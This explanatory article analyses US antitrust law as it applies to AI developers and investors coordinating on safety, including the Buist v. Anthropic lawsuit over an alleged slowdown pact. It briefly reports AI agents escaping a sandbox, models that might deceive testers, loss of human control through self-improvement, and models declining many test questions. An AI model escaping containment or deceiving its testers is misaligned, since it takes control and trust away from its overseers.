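# Antitrust limits on AI companies and their investors acting together for safety

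## What competition law forbids and why AI safety agreements raise the question

Antitrust law, which most of the world calls competition law, prohibits agreements and conduct that harm competition. In the United States, it rests on three federal statutes: the Sherman Act (1890), the Clayton Act (1914), and the Federal Trade Commission Act (1914). Its premise is that rivalry keeps prices down and quality up, so competing firms should decide separately what to make, how much to make, and when to sell it.

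Some proposals for making artificial intelligence safer ask competing frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, to agree to stop or slow work on certain models under shared conditions. This is called a coordinated pause. Whether American law permits one was discussed mostly in law journals until September 2026, when a lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact brought the question before a court.

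### What a plaintiff has to prove

The most important provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act. OpenJurist's *15 USC 1* reproduces its wording, which covers every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court long ago limited the Act to unreasonable restraints. Read literally, it would also prohibit a great deal of ordinary business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, gives the example of two people forming a partnership, which in a sense restrains trade but might not do so unreasonably.

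A claim under Section 1 therefore needs an agreement and an unreasonable restraint, and a private plaintiff must also show injury. The Ninth Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states, used a slightly longer list in a case about the National Football League's television package. It looked for an agreement between two or more parties, an intention to harm or restrain trade, actual injury to competition, and the plaintiff's standing to sue.

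A violation of Section 1 requires an agreement, so a company that decides by itself to shelve a product does not violate the section, however much its customers suffer. The agreement need not be a signed contract. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, quotes the Justice Department's manual in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), noting that in a criminal case an "understanding or meeting of the minds" is enough and that prosecutors need not prove that anyone acted on it.

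A private plaintiff must have suffered the kind of harm that the antitrust laws exist to prevent, such as paying more because suppliers colluded. Losing business because two rivals merged and became more efficient does not qualify.

### Restraints that courts condemn outright and restraints that they weigh

Suppose three flour mills supply all the bakeries in a region and agree to close every Friday. This is a horizontal agreement, because the mills compete with each other, and an output restriction, because they will grind less flour. Flour becomes scarcer and its price rises, even though the mills never discussed price. A court would ordinarily apply the per se rule, which makes some agreements illegal regardless of their effects or the reasons for them. A bakery that sued would have to prove the agreement and its own loss. The mills could not argue in defense that the price hardly moved,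 or that closing on Fridays made dust explosions less likely.

Now suppose the same mills jointly pay for a laboratory that tests grain for poisonous mould, and each mill still decides how much to grind. The agreement is still horizontal, but a court would probably judge it under the rule of reason, weighing its harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The judge would ask how much of the region's flour the three mills sell, whether bakeries could buy elsewhere, and whether the mills were using the laboratory to swap production plans.

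Courts decide most antitrust cases by examining a restraint's effects on competition. Only a small category of restraints is illegal per se, meaning without that inquiry. According to the headnotes to the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018), these restraints nearly always reduce competition and output, and typically only agreements between competitors qualify. Agreements to restrict output are an established example. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court grouped them with price-fixing and explained that courts ordinarily condemn both "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

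This classification matters a great deal for a safety agreement, because a good motive is no defence under the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, defendants can try to justify the agreement, but only by its benefits to competition, such as a better or cheaper product. A lower risk of catastrophe for the public is not clearly a benefit of that kind.

### Who can sue, and for what

Four kinds of enforcer can act against the same agreement. The FTC's guide to enforcement describes their powers, and a US government submission for the OECD's *Relationship Between Public and Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2015) adds detail on state enforcement and private suits.

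| Enforcer | Route | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Civil and criminal cases under the Sherman Act | Court orders. In criminal cases, fines of up to $100 million for a company and $1 million for a person, or twice the gain or loss if that is more, and up to ten years in prison |
| Federal Trade Commission | Civil cases under the FTC Act, which every Sherman Act violation also breaches | Cease-and-desist orders and injunctions, and in some circumstances redress for consumers |
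| State attorneys general | Federal suits on behalf of residents, and suits under state antitrust law | Injunctions, damages for residents, and civil penalties under most states' laws |
| Private parties | Suits under the Sherman and Clayton Acts, and under state law | Treble damages (three times the proven loss), attorneys' fees and injunctions |

Most defendants are unlikely to go to prison. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes*, part of the manual for federal prosecutors, generally reserves criminal charges under Section 1 for per se violations among competitors, such as price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation. It does not list output restrictions, but its examples are only illustrative, so a lawyer advising a developer could not assume that such restrictions are exempt from criminal charges.

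Private lawsuits are the more likely danger. Businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases in the United States, and in 2014 they filed 844 in the federal district courts. Congress tripled the damages so that victims would find these expensive cases worth bringing. Lawyers often take them for a share of the winnings, and customers with small individual losses can sue together as a class. Members of a cartel are also jointly and severally liable, which means a plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one of them. If five developers agreed on an unlawful pause that cost their customers $1 billion, the award would be $3 billion, and one wealthy developer could end up paying all of it.

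None of these enforcers can bind all the others. Even if a federal administration favoured a pause and declined to prosecute, a state attorney general or a class of customers could still sue.

### Why developers would want to slow down together

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the standard explanation of why a cautious developer might not slow down alone to avoid that legal exposure. Careful development takes money and time. If several companies are building similar systems and each would rather finish first than second, a company that cuts its safety work moves faster. This improves its own likely place and worsens everyone else's, so the others have reason to cut theirs too. Once all have done so, their relative positions are about the same as before, but their systems are riskier.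 The paper takes this "race to the bottom" from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman and describes it as a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if all held back, but each expects to gain by not doing so.

They also put the choice into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to its rival's cooperating, where to cooperate is to keep up an acceptable level of safety work. Cooperating is the rational choice for the company if

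*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Here *a* is the company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both do. With invented payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so the company does better by cutting corners however much it trusts its rival. If the two sign a contract under which anyone who cuts corners forfeits 2, the right side drops to 3*p* − 1, and the company does better by cooperating at every level of trust. But that contract is also the first thing a plaintiff under Section 1 would have to prove.

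Competition law exists partly to stop firms from solving some of their collective action problems. Askell and colleagues gave the example of a price war, which the firms would like to end but which mostly benefits consumers. They thought a race in which companies neglect safety was different because it also harms outsiders, as pollution does.

Their argument has limits, some of which they acknowledged. It assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, but in many markets latecomers do better. They also had to explain why drug companies, which race too, do not sell ever more dangerous drugs. They answered that regulation, liability and customers' demands make unsafe products expensive in established industries, and that these pressures were weaker in AI. If so, stronger regulation or liability would ease the pressure to race without any agreement between rivals.

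They recommended correcting misconceptions, doing joint research that complies with antitrust law, being more open, and rewarding high safety standards, but they did not propose a halt. They stressed that companies could cooperate on safety while competing on research.

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took the argument further in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of its Anthropic Institute. The essay concerns recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark wrote that AI had not reached that point and might never do so, but that it could arrive sooner than most institutions were ready for. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Favaro and Clark worried that small flaws in today's models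 might compound as models built further models, until people lost control of them. OpenAI had published its own concerns about recursive self-improvement in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

At the end of the essay, Favaro and Clark wrote that if there were systems for checking that developers around the world had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is an expectation, well short of a promise, and its conditions are demanding. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and someone would have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that cheated might take the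 lead. Favaro and Clark conceded that Anthropic could pause alone at once, but that this would mainly change which developer leads, and could leave everyone less safe if the least careful developers caught up.

Some researchers doubted the motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* pointed out that the call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and sceptics read such warnings as business strategy. An antitrust lawyer would also suspect a commercial motive, because developers that pause together save the cost of their next training runs while still selling their existing models, and none has to fear that another participant will overtake it. Cartels form for reasons like these, and the commercial benefit remains even if the concern about safety is sincere.

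Much cooperation on safety raises little or none of this difficulty. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety work, and common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models in 2025. These arrangements look more like the mills' grain laboratory, though exchanging sensitive business information can create a separate antitrust problem.

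A coordinated pause looks more like the Friday closure. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes it as "in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products". Felstead adds that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defectors, are also evidence of the agreement and its terms. Looser arrangements carry less legal risk but may achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technologies that could threaten humanity's survival, published an open letter asking all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

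### Investors as a second source of pressure

Shareholders can also press AI developers for slower or safer development by voting, proposing resolutions or meeting privately with management, and they have more influence when they act together. An investor alliance is a group of investors who make common commitments about how they will try to influence companies' behavior. The best-known examples concern the climate.

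Such pressure raises a separate competition question when the same investor holds shares in several competing companies, which economists call common ownership. An investor with a stake in all three flour mills profits if all three close on Fridays, even if each mill's manager would rather take customers from the other two. If the investor asks each manager to close, the managers can coordinate without ever speaking to each other.

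Besides Section 1, investors must comply with Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids share acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. As reproduced on OpenJurist, the section exempts people who buy shares solely for investment and do not use them, "by voting or otherwise", to bring about or attempt a substantial lessening of competition. An index fund that holds shares in every large AI developer easily fits that description if it leaves their managers alone, but the exemption is less clearly available if the fund uses its shares to press every developer for the same slowdown. A group of states has already sued large asset managers on a similar theory about coal.

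## The case that a joint slowdown is illegal

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, four people who pay for AI chatbots allege that Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), SpaceXAI (Grok) and Google (Gemini) agreed to slow the improvement of their models. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reports that their only claim is under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs come from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

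The plaintiffs regard the alleged pact as a familiar antitrust violation in a new industry. They argue that competitors who agree to hold back improvements to their products restrict output and quality, and that courts have condemned such agreements for more than a century. In their view, a paying subscriber to Claude or ChatGPT is in much the same position as a bakery whose flour suppliers all agree to close on Fridays.

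### The statements of July to September 2026

Plaintiffs in a cartel case usually have to infer a secret agreement from price movements or hope that a court will order the defendants to hand over their emails. The *Buist* plaintiffs instead allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that their filing contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. Every fact in it comes from a named executive's public statement or a press report, so the case depends heavily on who said what and when.

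The earliest statement dates from July 2026. High-ranking employees of several leading developers signed it, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. The plaintiffs identify the signatories as executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July.

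On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), the essay that the plaintiffs treat as the proposal. His website gives only the month, but the French journal Le Grand Continent had published the full text by that evening (Puel 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, a strategy he called a "race to the top". He now thought that this was not enough, partly because AI had advanced so quickly since about the summer. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, though he added that progress would still seem fast.

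In the passages that matter most to the lawsuit, as the plaintiffs quote them, Amodei called for "industry-wide coordination" among frontier developers to set "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", which would let them slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, reposted the essay within about an hour with the words "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier. According to Huamani, all three replied on the day the essay appeared.

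Press reports are less clear about the date of Altman's best-known remark. He wrote that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting on "the work of providing this confidence". Huamani describes this only as his response to Amodei, which could suggest 12 September, while Stan dates it to 14 September. The plaintiffs also quote Altman as saying on 14 September that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

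On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs sued three days later.

### From public statements to an agreement

The plaintiffs describe these events as if they were the making of a contract, with Amodei's essay as the offer, the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as the acceptance, and Lehane's account as confirmation that the parties had begun to act. A common understanding would be enough to show an agreement, but an opinion shared by several executives would not.

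Amodei's phrase about commercial advantage helps the case that a joint slowdown is illegal. Someone worried about safety would see it as restating the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described, but an antitrust plaintiff would see a company that will restrain itself only if its competitors promise to do the same. Much the same could be said of a flour mill that wants to close on Fridays but will do so only if its competitors agree to close too.

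The complaint relies even more on the exchange over the waiver, which Stan calls the spine of the case. The plaintiffs point out that no waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption, and that no agency compelled the companies to act. They cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies saw their plan as coordination between competitors, and the decision to go ahead without permission as evidence of intent.

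This inference is open to doubt. Companies often ask whether a plan is lawful before they adopt it, so a request for permission can equally suggest that they have not yet agreed. The plaintiffs also read Altman's sentence too broadly. He said that OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence", which might mean joint testing or common safety standards, neither of which obviously requires an exemption. Whether he meant a slowdown depends on what the companies had been discussing, which Lehane's statement does not establish.

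Another of Altman's remarks similarly differs from the plaintiffs' argument. In the passage that Huamani quotes, the plaintiffs object to an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", whereas Altman compared progress with what it "otherwise could be". A company that moves more slowly than its engineers could manage may simply be careful. Its pace raises an antitrust issue only if it is slower than competition would have produced, and only if the company slowed down because its rivals agreed to do the same.

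### Slower improvement as an overcharge

The subscribers in *Buist* complain that they got less for the same price, whereas most antitrust plaintiffs complain that a price went up. According to Levine, they argue that the companies sell and price paid subscriptions on the promise of access to their most capable models and continuing improvements. If the companies agree to slow those improvements, subscribers pay the same monthly fee for less, and the plaintiffs call the difference a quality-adjusted overcharge.

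Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and six months of full competition would raise the model's quality from 100 to 120 on some agreed scale. If a pact holds quality to 110, the subscriber pays $20 for eleven-twelfths of the quality competition would have delivered. At the competitive price per unit of quality, the subscription should cost $18.33, so the overcharge is $1.67 a month, or $5 once the court trebles it. For ten million subscribers, the trebled damages are $50 million a month.

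These numbers are invented, and the most important is the 120. Nobody can observe how good the models would have become without a pact, so expert witnesses would have to estimate it, perhaps from the pace of earlier releases. They would also have to put a money value on the difference. A six-month delay might matter a good deal to a programmer who hands whole projects to a chatbot and go unnoticed by someone who uses the same subscription to tidy up emails.

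The theory is plausible, however. Antitrust law has long treated quality as something on which firms compete, and a rule that covered only prices would let competitors agree to make their products worse. If four carmakers agreed to delay a better engine for two years without changing their prices, a court could easily see how drivers might be harmed. The engine would at least have a specification, but it is much harder to establish how good an unreleased AI model would have been.

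Press accounts of the complaint identify the products at issue as paid subscriptions to the four chatbots, but do not set out a formal product market, meaning the range of products that customers would accept as substitutes. The plaintiffs might not need to define a market in detail if a court condemned the alleged pact outright, but the definition could decide the case if the court weighed the pact's effects. The four defendants would look dominant in a narrow market of paid subscriptions. A broader market might include free chatbots and models from developers outside the suit, such as Meta, and the defendants could then argue that dissatisfied subscribers were able to switch.

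The plaintiffs want to represent a nationwide class of people who pay for the four services. They ask for a jury trial, treble damages, and an injunction under Section 16 of the Clayton Act. The injunction may matter more to the companies than the damages. A judge could order them to stop discussing the pace of development or to disband a working group, but seems unlikely to order a developer to train its next model faster.

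### What the plaintiffs concede

The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies agree to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object if a developer decides by itself to slow down for safety. Huamani reports that they also do not object if the companies ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or seek an antitrust exemption. According to Stan, they do not allege that the companies' fears about AI are fake.

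Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, goes further and presents the lawsuit as a defence of safety. He told the press that AI could escape human control and kill people if powerful profit-making companies were allowed to control safety through private, self-serving agreements. On this view, competition makes each developer accountable for its own conduct, and where competition is not enough, the public should set limits through its government.

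These concessions let the plaintiffs avoid an argument about how dangerous AI is, which they might well lose. The concessions also remove some of the plaintiffs' own evidence. The July statement was addressed to the government, Amodei's waiver request sought permission that the plaintiffs say the companies may seek, and a promise by Altman to slow OpenAI down would be lawful if he had decided on it alone. The remaining evidence is Amodei's call for coordinated limits, the approving replies, and the private talks. The talks are potentially the most damaging of these, but the public knows the least about them.

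The distinction between acting alone and acting jointly will be hard to apply to what the companies have done since. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken toward them, and announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The plaintiffs' own position allows the delay if Anthropic decided on it alone, but if Anthropic acted on an understanding with its rivals, the delay would be the first visible sign that the pact was working.

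### The state of the case and its weak points

By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded in court. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins has scheduled an initial conference for 23 December. A magistrate judge can decide a civil case only if the parties consent, so a transfer to a district judge would be routine and would not indicate how strong the case is.

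Searches up to early December 2026 found no report of an answer, a motion to dismiss, a change of judge or a related suit. But court filings often go unreported, and the October deadlines have passed, so the companies have probably either responded or obtained more time. None of the companies immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment the day after the suit was filed, and Fortune's version of the AP story, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), contains no reply either.

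The most obvious weakness in the lawsuit, even without a reply from the defendants, is its timing. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared, and no subscriber could have received a noticeably worse product by then. Levine explains that they accept that development takes months and that the effect has not yet reached the products on sale. They answer that the pact has already changed each company's incentives to invest and to release new models, and that its continuation is itself an injury that a court can stop.

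That answer supports the request for an injunction better than the claim for damages. Section 16 covers threatened losses as well as past ones, so the plaintiffs can ask a judge to act before the harm arrives if the threat is real, but damages require a loss that has already happened. An amended complaint could draw on many months of releases, which may reduce this weakness in the damages claim, but in September 2026 the overcharge was still close to zero.

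The plaintiffs would have to separate the effect of the alleged pact from the effects of security incidents, shortages of computing power and research that went badly. For example, Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its AI agents had again escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running them safely. A pause of that kind could delay the next ChatGPT model whether or not Altman had agreed to anything with Amodei.

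The terms of the alleged agreement are also unclear. None of the statements quoted in press accounts of the complaint specifies a rate of progress, a date, a particular model or a penalty for breaking the agreement. Altman did commit OpenAI to something definite when he accepted the first step of Amodei's three-part plan, but accepting that step does not amount to accepting the other two. A vague understanding can still violate Section 1, but the vaguer it is, the harder it is to show that anyone followed it.

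The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest. The plaintiffs trace the July statement to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Lehane's account of the talks concerns the same three companies. SpaceXAI's connection appears to rest mainly on Musk's three-word post, which may have signaled that he was joining a pact or only that he agreed with an essay. If a court found that SpaceXAI had joined an unlawful cartel, it could be made to pay the whole award, as any member can.

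### Safety as protection for companies already ahead

The lawsuit reflects a broader suspicion that powerful companies will use safety to protect their position. Madhavi Singh set out this suspicion in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, before Amodei's essay appeared. She wrote about Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic formed around Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of security flaws in a single day. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to more than 40 companies that maintain critical infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, on condition that they use it only to find and fix flaws.

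Singh accepts that the security risks are real but thinks the arrangement could violate Section 1 in two ways. The members privately share technical information and best practices, and the Justice Department has made clear that exchanging information can be unlawful even if it never leads to explicit price-fixing. The consortium might also amount to a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies act together to deny outsiders something they need to compete. Google can use the model to repair its browser before smaller rivals can repair theirs, and CrowdStrike gains a similar advantage over security firms outside the group. Singh adds that the membership criteria were unclear and that several large companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Oracle, were absent.

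Singh is also wary of taking developers' warnings at face value. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as potentially too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it had feared did not follow after its release. That history gives a court reason to ask for evidence, but it does not prove that a later warning about a far more capable system is wrong. Singh wants the government to supervise safety alliances, rather than have companies abandon them, so that they do not become "a front for an illegal cartel".

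Her argument applies only partly to a slowdown. Glasswing may harm the companies it leaves out, whereas a pause among the leading developers would restrain the participants, and companies outside it could use the time to catch up. The pause would protect the leaders mainly if outsiders were too far behind to benefit, or if it came with rules that outsiders also had to follow.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was similarly suspicious of Amodei's essay. He agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, which he blames on a handful of lightly regulated companies competing for customers and investors' money. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and claimed a potential market of $30 trillion.

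The leading company has a reason to favor a rule that slows everyone equally, because it would keep its lead. The trailing companies would save money on training, but they would also give up some of their chance to overtake the leader, which gives them a motive to refuse. This makes it harder to explain why all four would join a pact purely to protect their positions.

Common standards pose a more direct risk to newcomers than a temporary pause does. If the largest developers ran the kind of industry body that Hassabis proposed, they could write requirements that they already met but a smaller company could not afford to meet. Such rules might make AI safer but leave customers with fewer developers to choose from.

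## The case that existing law already leaves enough room

The *Buist* plaintiffs object to a joint slowdown, but most of the safety work that AI developers could do together doesn't involve one. Developers can exchange research, warn each other about attacks, write technical standards and lobby Congress together, and American law permits much of each. Some antitrust specialists therefore doubt that the companies need the waiver Amodei asked for. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Miller points to several existing options that offer different degrees of legal protection and outside oversight.

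Some of the industry's critics also reject an exemption, because they distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. If the law already allows useful cooperation, companies that insist on an exemption may want it for another purpose.

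### What the Chamber of Commerce's experts answered

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts to suppose that competing AI firms agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. It asked whether antitrust law should treat this as ordinary cooperation that helps competition or whether it needs special protection, and published a selection of their answers in November 2026 (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

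The Chamber suggested two answers. One is that no exemption is necessary, because existing principles can already distinguish narrow, genuine safety cooperation from "naked restraints", agreements whose only real purpose is to limit competition. The other is that an agreement to slow innovation is so obviously risky, whatever its motive, that companies need an exemption or official guidance.

Most respondents opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. The Chamber quotes seven answers, six of which reject an exemption. One of the six thought a standard-setting organization could deal with safety concerns under current law, but accepted that some companies would be too afraid of lawsuits to cooperate. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but wanted the agencies to answer companies' requests for advice promptly. A third agreed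 that guidance might help but had little confidence in today's agencies. The seventh would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, and feared a slippery slope without one.

This is weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers in general think. The Chamber chose the panel, and *The Prompt Report* (2025), the Chamber's page about the project, listed 25 members when it was updated in July 2025. Most are former senior officials of the Justice Department or the FTC, so they know how enforcers reason. But the Chamber publishes their answers without names, so readers cannot tell whether a given answer came from someone who advises an AI company. Members may skip a question, for instance to avoid a conflict of interest, and the Chamber does not say how many answered this one.

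The answers also do not settle whether a slowdown would be legal. An expert may think existing law is good enough because it would prohibit one. One respondent who opposed an exemption said the major developers had already shown that they do not act on the right incentives, and wanted regulation that applies before harm occurs. Another disliked the Chamber's first option because it encourages agencies and courts to weigh lost competition against safety, which Supreme Court precedent may forbid. Neither seems likely to defend a private agreement to pause. The survey supports the claim that safety cooperation needs no new statute if it is of a kind that courts already accept.

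### Sharing research and warnings

Sharing technical safety information is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that sharing information between competitors is not illegal per se, because it sometimes makes a market more competitive. Courts look at what the companies share, how concentrated the market is, and whether the information would help them coordinate.

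Suppose a developer discovers a prompt that disables the safeguards on its own model, and sends it to two competitors so they can test theirs. The competitors learn how to repair a fault and very little about the sender's business. The message becomes riskier if the developer adds that it will postpone its next release by two months to work on the problem. The competitors then know they need not hurry for two months, and a plaintiff could describe the message as an invitation to wait.

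The main channel for such exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could make a model unsafe, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A member that finds in testing that a model could help someone build a biological weapon therefore has an established way to warn the others.

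The Forum's public description of the agreement mentions no duty to delay or withdraw a model. Each member hears the warning and decides for itself what to do, which makes the arrangement fairly safe under Section 1. This independence also limits what the arrangement can achieve, since a member may release its model despite the warning. Three of the four *Buist* defendants belong to companies that signed in 2025, while xAI, now SpaceXAI, did not sign.

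In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could test the underlying model. They published their results that August, including some unflattering ones. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models avoided many factual errors by declining to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in some tests.

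The exercise covered only publicly available models. Felstead suggests that the companies may have feared closer regulatory scrutiny of tests on unreleased models. They may equally have wanted to protect trade secrets. Testing a released model reveals little about a competitor's plans, but testing an unreleased one reveals roughly what it can do and when it might go on sale. Tests before release are still more useful for safety, because the developer can hold the model back. An independent evaluator could reduce the antitrust risk by testing every company's unreleased models and giving each company only its own results.

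### The 2015 cybersecurity statute

Congress has already exempted one kind of warning from the antitrust laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the government and each other, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. The exemption covers exchanges of threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. If hackers try to steal the files that make up one developer's model, the developer can tell its competitors how the attack worked and how to block it.

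The act covers much less of AI safety than its name might suggest. A model that deceives its testers, or that gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus, does not obviously threaten anyone's computer network. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the existing wording covers relevant research shared between developers, but thinks this is uncertain enough that Congress should add an express provision for AI. The act also states that it does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of information about future competitive planning, and sharing a timetable for a joint pause would very likely count as such an exchange.

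The exemption is also temporary, and Congress has twice let it lapse. The act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for several days before Congress extended it to the end of September (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill has since extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

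In a letter of 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to use the annual defense bill to renew the cyber information-sharing law for ten years (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that advanced AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have to share information faster too. The renewal is in the House version of the bill but not the Senate's. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if it includes a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

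Another lapse of CISA 2015 would not make sharing cyber threat information illegal. The 2025 lapse removed the act's liability and antitrust protections (Friedman, *Senate continuing resolution includes CISA 2015 reauthorization, reversing reductions in force*, 2025). Ordinary antitrust law still applied, but in 2014, before the act existed, the Justice Department and the FTC had jointly stated that properly designed sharing of this information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies kept sharing during the 2025 lapse, although they had to reassess the risks, according to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). This supports the view that companies can cooperate without an exemption, at least where they have done so for years and the agencies have said they approve. AI developers have a shorter history of cooperating and fewer such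 assurances from the agencies.

### Cooperation against copying

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer asks a competitor's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers.

At a conference that month, a journalist asked Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the report. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he declined to discuss the arrangement specifically, but called it "certainly something that we monitor in the AI space". He said he wanted American AI to be a giant globally and was open to "creative solutions", but that his division still had to crack down on unlawful collaboration. The companies could take some comfort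 from his tone, but he did not approve the arrangement.

The arrangement may also be more modest than it sounds. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that American companies are not collaborating against distillation, and attributes this to uncertainty about antitrust law. The two accounts conflict unless the companies are sharing some warnings but stopping well short of a joint defence.

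Antitrust lawyers have reason to be cautious. If OpenAI tells Google what suspicious questioning looks like and Google checks its own accounts, the companies have shared a security warning, but an agreement among the three developers to cut off a named customer is a boycott. A legitimate business that they wrongly suspect could lose access to three of the best models at once. The developers also have a commercial interest in stopping copies, which compete with their own products at lower prices. The 2015 act may not help them much, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service. A copier that opens accounts under false names and asks millions of ordinary questions might argue that it only broke those terms.

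### Joint research and common standards

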